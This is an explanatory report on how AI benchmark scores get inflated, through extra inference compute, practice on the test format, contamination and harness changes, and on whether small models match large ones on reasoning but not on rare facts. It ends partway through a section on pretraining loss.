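# Benchmark inflation: which gains in AI test scores are real, and which come from inference compute or training tricks

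## What a benchmark score measures and what can raise it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, coding jobs or puzzles, and the score is usually the percentage that a system gets right. Benchmark inflation occurs when a score rises more than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A model's score on a mathematics test can rise from 50% to 70% because the model has become better at mathematics. The score can also rise because the model writes ten times as much before it answers, because its developer trained it on exercises in the same format, or because the questions leaked into its training data.

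Benchmarking is older than language models. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reduces it to a few rules: split the data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, and rank the models on the test set. The resulting rankings have steered the whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the deep learning boom to 2012, when a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews around 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the limits of benchmarking. Keeping the training set and the test set apart is an old problem that language models have made much worse, because they learn from text gathered across the internet, where test questions also circulate.

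### From pretraining to an answer

A language model is a neural network, a web of connected nodes. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that set how strong each connection is. Large models have many billions of parameters. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

In pretraining, the developer produces a base model by running a very large amount of text through a network and adjusting its parameters to better predict the next token. The computation required is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text held out from training, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the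 frontier*). So if a benchmark score jumps while loss barely changes, a generally stronger base model is an unlikely explanation.

Post-training is everything after pretraining. The form that matters most for recent scores is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model produces several answers to a task whose answer a program can check, such as an equation or a piece of code with unit tests. The program checks each answer, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token sequences that led to the correct answers more likely. This repeats over many tasks.

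Models trained this way learn to write out their working, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. They are known as reasoning models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and defended that answer. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and settled on the coffee bean.

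A model's working costs money because it uses inference compute, the computation spent when the model answers. Testers usually count this in tokens or in cost per task. The last factor is the harness, also called scaffolding, which is the software around the model in a test: prompts, tools, memory, retries and the rule for picking a final answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress since January 2025 has come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. A rising score is therefore much weaker evidence of a bigger model than it used to be.

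### What can raise a score

The traditional way to raise a score is to train a larger model. More parameters and more training text improve the model's predictions and let it store more facts, so the user gets a real and broad benefit. The developer spends more on pretraining, and the user pays more per token because a larger network needs more computation to produce each one.

Users get the most for their money when developers improve training without making the model larger. Cleaner data, better algorithms or more reinforcement learning can make a model more capable with the same number of parameters, and an answer of the same length costs no more than before. The gains can be uneven, though, because small models catch up with older large ones much more readily on reasoning than on rare facts.

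More inference compute raises both scores and the cost per question, and the size of the gain depends heavily on the test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested six models from 2025 and early 2026 with far larger token budgets than published tests usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens per question added about 12 points. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose about as much with a tenfold increase, although the sample had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, where medical conversations are graded using physicians' rubrics, the extra tokens added 0.3 points.

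Users don't get all of this gain, because someone with a real question has no answer key to check answers against. In the tests, the models could resubmit answers and get full credit if any one of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the software reported whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it did not.

Training on the test task means training on the kind of task that a benchmark uses, without using its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, took 56 base models and fitted their accuracy A to the formula

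A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which scores start to climb, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. After the three researchers gave every model the same extra training on multiple-choice questions or math exercises, the lead fell to half a point on both tests.

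The researchers also ran the experiment in the other direction, giving this kind of extra training to only some of the older models. This produced leads of about 9 and 22 points, similar to the ones they had set out to explain. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Practice with the format would explain that pattern, but better memory of particular questions would not.

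Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not treat training on the kind of task a benchmark tests as cheating. That seems right for GSM8K, because a model that has practised word problems is better at solving them, and some people need them solved. Skill at choosing among four lettered options is much less useful outside an exam. Such training is attractive partly because it takes little compute compared with pretraining.

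Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, can raise a score with almost no benefit to the user. It takes no effort from the developer and often happens by accident. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured this effect using 2,048 newly written groups of coding tasks, each with a private fact that determined which of four options was correct. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the groups. Exposure to the facts raised accuracy by 3 to 11 points, and part of the gain remained when Singh reworded or restructured the tasks. The training repeated each record 32 times, so these figures do not apply to ordinary leaks.

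Developers can optimise toward a benchmark without any of its questions entering the training data. Google and Meta chose the pretraining mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures scored well on benchmarks. This selection favours the skills that the benchmarks test, and those skills may work just as well on new questions, whereas a memorised answer helps only with the same question or very similar ones.

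Changing the harness or grading rule can move a score without any change to the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the harness alone makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The computer's memory and processing power can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test that varied only these resources while running one Claude model with one harness on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model scored 6 points higher with the most generous setting than with the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let the model finish tasks using methods that needed more resources than the tighter settings allowed.

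Users benefit from a better harness if they can run it on their own work, though they pay for its extra steps. Some harnesses fit the test too closely to help with other work. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4-mini wrote a harness for itself and gained 0.17 to 0.22 (on a scale where 1 is a perfect score) on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. The strongest harnesses in that paper turned regularities of the benchmark into code that is of little use on problems without them. A more lenient grading rule helps users only if the old rule rejected good answers.

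### The 2024 proposal: write the test a twin

If a public test may have leaked, the obvious check is to give the model a new test that cannot have leaked. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner et al., 2024) proposed measuring inflation as the gap, in percentage points, between a model's score on a public benchmark and its score on a newly written test designed to match it. The paper calls the new test a retro-holdout because it is written after the benchmark is published, whereas machine learning researchers normally set a holdout aside before publishing a dataset.

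The difficulty is to show that the twin is equally hard. Haimes and colleagues worked on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular false answers, and wrote new entries for its section on misconceptions without any help from language models. The new set, Retro-Misconceptions, then had to pass four checks:

- Models from before TruthfulQA's release had to score about the same on both sets.
- A classifier that tried to tell old entries from new ones had to do no better than chance. It was right 53.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing.
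- People who had to pick the new entry out of three had to fail as well. They found it 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing.
- A numerical comparison of the entries' meanings had to show no significant difference.

Twenty models then took both tests. Some scored as much as 16 points lower on the twin. GPT-4 dropped 11 points and the open model Mistral 7B dropped 8.5.

The result is good evidence that familiarity with a public test can raise scores by many points, but the individual figures are less certain. Haimes and colleagues used three old, weak models to compare the difficulty of the two tests. For two of those models the margin of error was 7 to 8 points, so the twin could be somewhat harder than the original and still pass the check. They also covered only part of one benchmark, as they acknowledge. GSM1k, another team's twin of GSM8K, failed the same checks, which shows how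 hard it is to write a faithful copy.

The gap between a model's scores on a test and its twin can reveal dependence on particular questions, but not training on the test task. The twin has the same format as the original, so a model that has practised the format does well on both. The 19-point lead on GSM8K that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues explained by practice could therefore be just as large on a perfect twin.

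Haimes and colleagues suggested that benchmark makers keep some questions private and retire a test once the gap between public and private scores becomes significant. Later work has looked for signs of inflation that are easier to obtain. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), for instance, compares results across benchmarks to find scores that shift upward after a test's release.

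### Splitting a 20-point rise

A genuine gain is an improvement that holds on fresh tasks of the same kind at a stated inference budget. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the gain holds on fresh tasks, how many tokens it takes, and how far it spreads to other skills. A model can do well on any one of these and poorly on the others.

In an invented example, an old model scores 50% on a public mathematics test with 10,000 tokens per question. Its successor, which is the same size, scores 70% with 40,000. A tester writes fresh questions of the same kind and runs both models on the public and fresh questions at both token budgets.

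| Model and budget | Public questions | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, 10,000 tokens | 50 | 50 |
| Old model, 40,000 tokens | 52 | 52 |
| New model, 10,000 tokens | 66 | 55 |
| New model, 40,000 tokens | 70 | 64 |

The new model's score of 70 drops by 6 points on fresh questions, and by 4 points on the public questions with the old token budget. Making both changes at once lowers it by 15 points, to 55. That leaves only 5 points of the 20-point gain that could be credited to better training, rather than the 10 a tester would get by subtracting the two separate drops.

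Either cause alone can produce the other 5 points. The new model can get some public questions right by recalling a leaked answer or by working the problem out at length, so it loses these points only if it can do neither. Familiarity with the public questions is therefore worth 6 points at the large budget and 11 at the small one, and there is no single correct figure for its share of the 20.

The genuine gain also depends on the token budget. At 10,000 tokens it is 5 points, from 50 to 55. At 40,000 it is 12, from 52 to 64, because the new model makes better use of a long chain of thought. Both gains are real, and both are smaller than the 20 points in the headline comparison of 70 with 50. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets over a wide range, largely because the newer models in their tests usually pulled ahead at large budgets. The tester would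 need other tests to learn whether the new model has also improved at chemistry or at recalling obscure dates.

Real causes also interact in this way. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports experiments in which continued pretraining on fresh text almost eliminated the advantage from leaked test questions. Post-training then brought it back and inflated scores by up to 4 points. A check of the base model alone would have missed most of the leak's effect.

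A percentage point is harder to gain near the top of the scale than in the middle. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) therefore uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, to divide score gains into shares, and warns that dividing raw points would bias those shares. The interaction remains in log-odds. In the invented case, the extra tokens add 0.18 on the public questions and 0.37 on the fresh ones, still about twice as much.

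Chance can also raise a score. Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings with one model on GPQA Diamond, a science test of 198 questions, and got averages from 74% to 80%. On a test that short, the difference is not statistically significant. If the invented test had 100 fresh questions, chance alone would typically move a score near 50% by about five points, as much as the entire genuine gain at the old budget.

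## Small models that match older large ones on reasoning but not on rare facts

Small language models keep reaching scores that only much larger ones used to reach. Mistral-7B, released in September 2023, has 7 billion parameters. Four months later, MiniCPM-1-2.4B did about as well on a set of common benchmarks with roughly a third as many. If the smaller model has the same abilities, users get them for less money. But a benchmark covers only some abilities, and a small model can match a large one on those while falling far behind on others.

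### The Densing Law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, turned the trend into a number, which they call capability density. It is the size of the reference model that would match a given model's score, divided by the given model's actual size:

ρ = N̂(S) / N

A model with N parameters and a benchmark score of S has an effective size of N̂(S), the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. The model's density is its effective size divided by its actual size, N̂(S)/N. A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model therefore has a density of 3.

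Nobody has a reference model in every size, so the researchers estimated a curve in two steps. They began by training six small models, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. They used these to fit a formula for how badly such models predict the right answers to benchmark questions:

L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

L is the loss on the answers, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Models this small mostly score no better than guessing, so the researchers used larger models from their own MiniCPM-3 series to fit an S-shaped curve for how scores rise as loss falls. Running the curve and then the formula backwards converts any score into a loss and then into a size, assuming the reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

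The scores come from five benchmarks. MMLU is the multiple-choice knowledge test, BBH contains logic puzzles, MATH contains competition mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP ask for short programs. Four of the five therefore test reasoning or coding. Xiao and colleagues computed the density of 29 open base models and fitted a line to the record holders at each date:

ln ρ_max = At + B

The growth rate A was about 0.0073 per day, so the record density doubled about every 95 days (ln 2 / 0.0073). Meta's Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, and by 2024 Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B had reached about 3. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports that the later journal version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, density grows about elevenfold in a year.

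The direction of this trend is much better supported than its speed. Scores rise roughly with the logarithm of size, so a slightly inflated score can greatly inflate a model's effective size. If ten times as many parameters add 20 points on some test, a lead of 7 points, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced to practice on MMLU-style questions, would multiply effective size by 10^(7/20), or about 2.2. Xiao and colleagues left out post-trained models partly to avoid this problem, but they concede that many developers mix similar exercises into pretraining, and they leave the correction to future work. Their reference curve also has to extend from models with under a billion parameters to models with hundreds of billions.

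Density also leaves out the cost of training. Llama-1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion, and the paper credits much of the rise in density to larger and cleaner training sets. So part of the gain comes from developers spending far more on each small model. Users still benefit, because their costs depend on the size of the model they use. A million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in December 2022. By August 2024, a million tokens from a better model cost 7.5 cents, although more efficient serving software also contributed to the drop.

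### Facts have to be stored somewhere

If density doubled every 3.5 months for every ability, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter model from two years earlier. That is plausible for solving equations, because one short procedure works for endless equations, but much less plausible for facts. A model can't work out from its other knowledge that National Pingtung University of Education dates from 1940. Picking one year out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, which the model has to store in its parameters.

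Bojie Li, chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI, built a test called Incompressible Knowledge Probes around this argument in 2026. It has 1,400 short factual questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest tier includes a question about the capital of Portugal, the second includes one about the composer of the ballet *Giselle*, and the fourth includes one about the founding year of the university in Pingtung. Many of the hardest questions name a little-known computer scientist and ask for the person's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

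Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six landmark models, from Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went into the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly, and the seventh tier held the questions that all six got wrong.

The LessWrong post *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, by two researchers who sign as Benjamin and Lawrence, cites two published estimates of how much an ordinary network can memorise, 2 bits and 3.6 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with 70 billion parameters can hold 17.5 gigabytes of facts, and one with 0.6 billion can hold 150 megabytes. If the large model's memory is nearly full, the small one cannot hold all the same facts.

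That condition matters because the storage limit is a maximum, and a network can store much less. A developer with better data could in principle fit more facts into a network of the same size until it is full. We can't tell from information theory alone whether small models have been learning more facts over time, so this has to be measured.

Li's results do show a close link between size and factual recall. Li fitted the line

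A = α · log₁₀ N + β

to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, where A is the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the tiers. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points, and size explains 91% of the variation in scores. Li also predicted each model's size from its score, using a line fitted to the other 92. The typical error was a factor of about 1.5, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of 3.

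Li discarded the roughly 15% of candidate questions on which a smaller landmark model succeeded and a larger one failed. This makes this fit look somewhat better, because it favours questions on which performance rises with model size.

More inference compute makes little difference to these scores. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without a long chain of thought, and thinking added 2.3 points on average. The gain was largest on moderately obscure questions and disappeared in the hardest tier. Thinking can help a model retrieve a fact it half remembers, but not one it never stored.

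### Testing the law on rare facts

The Densing Law makes a definite prediction for this test. Li fitted an equation with both size and release date to 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026:

A = β₀ + β₁ · log₁₀ N + β₂ · months

The size coefficient β₁ is 0.149, so a tenfold increase in parameters is worth 14.9 points in this sample. Doubling a model's size adds log₁₀ 2 times that amount, which is 0.149 × 0.301 ≈ 0.045. If density doubles every 3.5 months, a model of fixed size should gain as much in 3.5 months as it would from doubling its parameters:

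0.045 / 3.5 ≈ 0.013 per month

The predicted gain is about 15 points a year. Li observed a gain of 0.0013 per month (95% interval −0.0004 to +0.0033), or about 1.6 points a year. The interval includes zero and lies far below the prediction.

The data rule out a 3.5-month doubling time for rare facts but are still consistent with slow progress. Dividing 0.045 by the top of the interval gives a doubling time of about 14 months, and dividing it by the central estimate gives nearly three years.

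The gap between the Densing Law and Li's result is unlikely to arise because the law tracks the record holder at each date while Li's equation covers all models. The best models could improve while the average stayed the same, but Li also fitted the same kind of equation to developers' published scores on standard benchmarks, and those fits show rapid progress at fixed size on some of them.

| Test | Open models | Gain per month at fixed size (points) |
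|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |
| Li's probes | 93 | 0.09 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more options | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 |

The more a test depends on reasoning, the faster small models have improved on it. On GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, models score about 24 points higher than models of the same size did a year earlier. On the two tests of bare facts, they score almost no higher. SimpleQA is a useful check because Li had no part in choosing its questions, although its result rests on only ten models.

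The table shows that progress at a fixed model size depends heavily on the skill, so a single doubling time for "capability" hides most of the variation. It doesn't show that the GPQA gains are genuine, because better reasoning, practice on science exams and leaked questions would all raise GPQA scores without improving recall of obscure founding dates.

### What survived the replication

The figures above come from Li's revised paper. The first version became widely known for the claim that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. OpenAI does not publish the model's size. Li had used the line to estimate it from GPT-5.5's score.

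Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code and found an undisclosed step. The first version subtracted a point for every wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero on a tier. According to the paper, these negative scores stood, but the code raised them to zero. This helped small models most because they guess freely. Models under 1 billion parameters rose from about −0.39 to 0.05, while those above 500 billion rose only from 0.51 to 0.57. The same range of model sizes now covered a much narrower range of scores, so each extra point at the top meant a far larger increase in estimated size.

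The two researchers also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as doubtful, mostly because a name fitted several people or places. One question is which country contains Cape Simpson. The answer in the key is Greenland, but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. In 86 cases, the researcher named in the question shared that name with at least one other well-cited researcher.

Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence warn against treating 1.5 trillion as the true size, and take the sixfold drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to arbitrary choices. The corrected line also isn't especially accurate for models of known size. Kimi K2.5 has about 1 trillion parameters, but the corrected line gives an estimate of 680 billion and the original line gave 3.1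 trillion.

The flat trend over time held up much better. In the first version it was −0.0010 per month, again with an interval that included zero. Benjamin and Lawrence refitted it with separate baselines for each developer and each model family, without the thinking variants, without the landmark models, and with and without the hidden floor. Every result was within 0.004 of zero, while the predicted trend was 0.0117. This makes sense because estimating the size of GPT-5.5 means extending a line to a model whose size nobody outside OpenAI can check, while the time trend compares open models whose sizes are public.

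They also rightly objected to Li's statement that the result falsifies the Densing Law. The result shows that the law fails on rare facts, which its five benchmarks barely covered, but the law still describes performance on those benchmarks.

Li accepted the criticism, replying under the post that the paper, code, data and website had taken about four days to produce with AI agents and had gone out without review. Li then tried twelve combinations of scoring rules and calibration models, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and concluded that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

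The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant, and removes 89 ambiguous questions. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 ranges from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Without a penalty, however, a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. The estimated size of Claude Opus falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to the later model refusing more questions.

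Growing caution could also hide real progress in the time trend, if newer models know more facts but decline to state them. The first version's scoring partly checks for this, because it ranked a refusal above a wrong guess. Growing caution would mostly have pushed that trend up, but it was still flat.

### VibeThinker-3B

If procedures take up little of a model's capacity and facts take up a lot, a tiny model should be able to match a huge one on reasoning while storing far fewer facts. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese internet company Sina Weibo, tests how far this can go. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, and focused on post-training.

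Stronger models wrote several worked solutions to each of many problems, and the small model learned to imitate the ones that passed a check. The researchers then trained it using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, first on mathematics, then code, then science. The training algorithm gave most weight to problems the model solved about half the time, because it learns little from problems it always or never solves. A further mathematics stage gave higher rewards to shorter correct solutions. The researchers then gathered good solutions from each stage, trained one model on all of them, and finally trained it to follow instructions.

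The scores below are percentages. AIME 2026 is a mathematics competition for high-school students, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 87.6 |

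VibeThinker-3B matches a model more than 200 times its size on the mathematics test and nearly matches it on the coding test. Xu and colleagues took the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards where they could, so the test settings may differ between models. They removed training examples that shared word sequences with the tests, but this filter can miss reworded test questions.

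The paper's most convincing evidence comes from running VibeThinker-3B on eight LeetCode programming contests held from late April to the end of May 2026, a few weeks before publication. It passed 123 of 128 attempts, against 122 for GPT-5.2, 116 for Kimi K2.5 and 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The attempts cover only 32 problems, with four tries at each, so small differences mean little. In one contest VibeThinker-3B and seven other models each passed 12 of 16 attempts, as they would if they had all failed the same problem on all four tries. Still, a model that had only memorised old tests would not do this well on new contests.

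Comparing models by parameter count can understate how much computation the small model uses. Its AIME score rises to 97.1 with an optional procedure that samples 32 solutions per problem and checks the main claims in each. Computation per token grows with the number of parameters in use, so even before the checking, 32 solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model take about as much computation as one solution of the same length from a model that uses 96 billion parameters for every token.

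Xu and colleagues explain their results with the parametric compression-coverage hypothesis. They argue that checkable reasoning fits into a compact core because it reuses operations such as searching, testing constraints and correcting errors, while broad knowledge needs many parameters because it covers countless separate facts and rare situations. They see their model's weaker score on GPQA Diamond as a sign of that limit. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025), the report on the earlier VibeThinker with 1.5 billion parameters, drew the same conclusion from a gap of 20 to 40 points between that model and the leading ones.

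The hypothesis is plausible, but GPQA Diamond is weak evidence for it. The earlier VibeThinker scored 46.7 on that test, and VibeThinker-3B, at twice the size, scored 70.2. Doubling a model's size adds only about 5 points on Li's probes, so most of the 23-point gain must have come from better training, which should not happen with knowledge if the hypothesis is right. Qwen3.5-4B is almost as small as VibeThinker-3B and scores 6 points higher, and the 14-billion-parameter Phi4-Reasoning-Plus reaches 81.9, about level with DeepSeek V3.2. GPQA was also the test in Li's table on which models of fixed size improved fastest. It evidently tests reasoning about science at least as much as memory for facts, and VibeThinker's deficit may be due as much to its focus on mathematics and code as to its size. Li's flat trend is much stronger evidence that rare facts don't compress.

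### Shrinking a finished model is a different thing

Research on compression, which makes a finished model smaller or cheaper to run, seems to contradict this. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared seven compression methods and reported that factual knowledge mostly survives while multi-step reasoning degrades sharply. Wanda, a pruning method, sets the parameters that appear least important to zero. After it zeroed half the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, the model kept 84% of its original score on knowledge tests and 40% on reasoning tests.

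Much of that contrast comes from the format of the tests. The knowledge tests are multiple choice, so guessing gets some answers right. On MMLU, which has four options per question, guessing alone scores 25%. The pruned model fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, which is a drop from 36.4 points above chance to 15.6, so it kept 43% of its above-chance score. Guessing is almost useless on GSM8K's word problems, where the model fell from 76.8% to 19.5% and kept 25% of its score. Reasoning still declined more, but 43 against 25 is a much smaller difference than 84 against 40.

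The difference doesn't always shrink. von Rad and colleagues also tested Minitron-Depth, a version of the same model with half its layers removed and some retraining on the original's outputs. It kept only 39% of the original's GSM8K score but nearly all of its MMLU score, even after subtracting the score expected from guessing. So the finding is real, at least for the fairly common knowledge that MMLU tests, which is far less obscure than the facts in Li's upper tiers.

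Damage would hit reasoning harder because a solution with ten steps fails if any one step fails. If each step works 99% of the time, the solution works about 90% of the time. If damage lowers each step to 90%, the solution works about 35% of the time. A question that takes one step would drop only from 99% to 90%. Reasoning can therefore be fragile in a damaged network and still need few parameters in a network that learned it at that size. Von Rad and colleagues also found that using reasoning examples to decide which parameters to remove improved the pruned models' reasoning scores by up to 50%, so part of the damage came from removing the wrong parameters.

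*When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. It studied DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and concluded that the number of parameters matters more for knowledge than for reasoning. Much of the evidence comes from "distilled" versions of R1, which are existing Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's written answers. Despite the name, they contain no part of R1's own network.

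| Model | Parameters | Average of three reasoning tests | MuSiQue, exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 83.1 | 17.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 70 billion | 81.8 | 13.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 82.2 | 2.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 8 billion | 65.2 | 0.0 |

MuSiQue questions require linking several facts, and the models had to answer them from memory. The 32-billion-parameter model is within a point of R1 on reasoning but gets about a sixth as many MuSiQue questions right. Llama and Qwen differ in pretraining text as well as size.

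When Zhang and colleagues removed parameters from a finished model, reasoning lost its advantage. Pruning half of the 70-billion-parameter model cut its score on the 2024 AIME from 65.6 to 23.3 and its MuSiQue score from 13.3 to 6.7. Mathematics fell proportionally more than recall, as it had in the pruned Llama that von Rad and colleagues tested.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. Training a small model well can give it most of a large model's reasoning but little of its rare knowledge, while pruning a finished model badly damages its reasoning and preserves varying amounts of its common knowledge. The trend in the Densing Law comes from small models that developers trained well. Xiao and colleagues also examined several pruned and distilled models, and all but Gemma-2-9B had a lower density than the original. They suspect that the compressed models got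 too little training after compression.

### A knowledge test on which newer models did improve

*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the claim about facts more directly. Its benchmark, KINA, has 899 questions from 261 academic disciplines. Newer Qwen models do better on it than older ones of about the same size. Between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, the score rose from 21.5% to 28.5% at 4 billion parameters and from 22.3% to 30.1% at 8 to 9 billion. Qwen3-32B scored 27.4%, while the slightly smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored 39.4%. The older and much larger Llama-3.1-405B scored 29.6%.

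Size also matters more in the newer generation. On this test, a tenfold increase in parameters adds 14.8 points in the Qwen3.5 family, compared with 7.6 in Qwen3. Better training helped all of these models, but it helped the larger ones most. This differs from what a casual reading of the Densing Law might suggest, which is that parameters become less useful as models improve.

KINA tests knowledge and reasoning together, which is probably why its results differ from those of Li's probes. Each question lists several statements, and each of the ten answer options is a different combination of them. A model must judge the statements together and can rule out combinations by reasoning. Reasoning models could also think at some length before answering. The version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained to think longer scored 24.8%, so about half of the improvement at that size may come from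 thinking.

When Jin and colleagues gave leading models a web search tool, the models' scores rose by only 1.5 to 5.2 points. If missing facts were the main obstacle, search should have helped more. This isn't conclusive, since some of the material may be hard to find online, but it is consistent with the models often having access to the relevant facts on this test and failing to combine them correctly.

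The label "knowledge benchmark" thus covers very different tests. Models of a given size have improved on GPQA Diamond and KINA, which test reasoning about specialised material, but have hardly improved on SimpleQA and Li's probes, which test recall of bare facts.

### Compressible does not mean inflated

A model with 3 billion parameters can tie with one of 671 billion on a mathematics competition without the competition being a bad test or the small model's score being fake. A score is inflated when it rises more than the ability behind it, regardless of how many parameters that ability requires. The rules of long division fit on an index card, yet a child who has learned them can divide numbers that nobody has ever divided before.

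Skills that can be compressed into a small model can also be valuable. People pay for working code and correct calculations, and they pay less when a smaller model can supply them. VibeThinker-3B did well on LeetCode problems that were only weeks old, so its coding ability extends to new tasks.

A better objection is that the skill may fit into 3 billion parameters because the tests cover such a narrow range of reasoning. Contest problems are short, self-contained and easy to check, and VibeThinker's training relied heavily on similar problems. The paper's own results give some support to this objection, since VibeThinker-3B is almost level with DeepSeek V3.2 on LiveCodeBench but scored 38.6 to DeepSeek's 48.4 on OJBench, another programming benchmark. This limits how far the gain extends, but the gain is still real on the problems where it holds.

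Missing facts matter less when a model can look them up. Zhang and colleagues point out that models do far better on MuSiQue when they can retrieve documents, and recommend retrieval for tasks that depend on knowledge. For many users, a small model that reasons well and has a search engine may be as good as a large one. But searching takes time and tokens, and a model may lack the knowledge it needs to search for the right thing, such as the name of a rare disease.

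Results on reasoning tests don't generalise to everything else. According to Tsinghua University's announcement of the Densing Law, every 3.5 months a model half the size can match the best current ones. That is roughly true of the benchmarks behind the law. In Li's data, the model size needed for a given score on rare facts takes more than a year to halve, if it halves at all. DeepSeek-R1 and the 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it appear equal on reasoning tests, but the smaller model is much worse at answering questions about the world.

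## Higher scores from nearly unchanged base models: GPT-4o to o3 and Claude 3.5 to 3.7

Post-training can make a small model match a much larger one on reasoning tests. It can also raise a company's scores while its base models hardly improve, but outsiders had to guess how often this happened because the leading companies kept their pretraining losses secret. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the company's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's curve twelve days later. Comparing these losses with benchmark results shows that some of the biggest jumps in scores in 2024 and 2025 came with almost no change in loss.

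### How a company measures loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the base model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester does this for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

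L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

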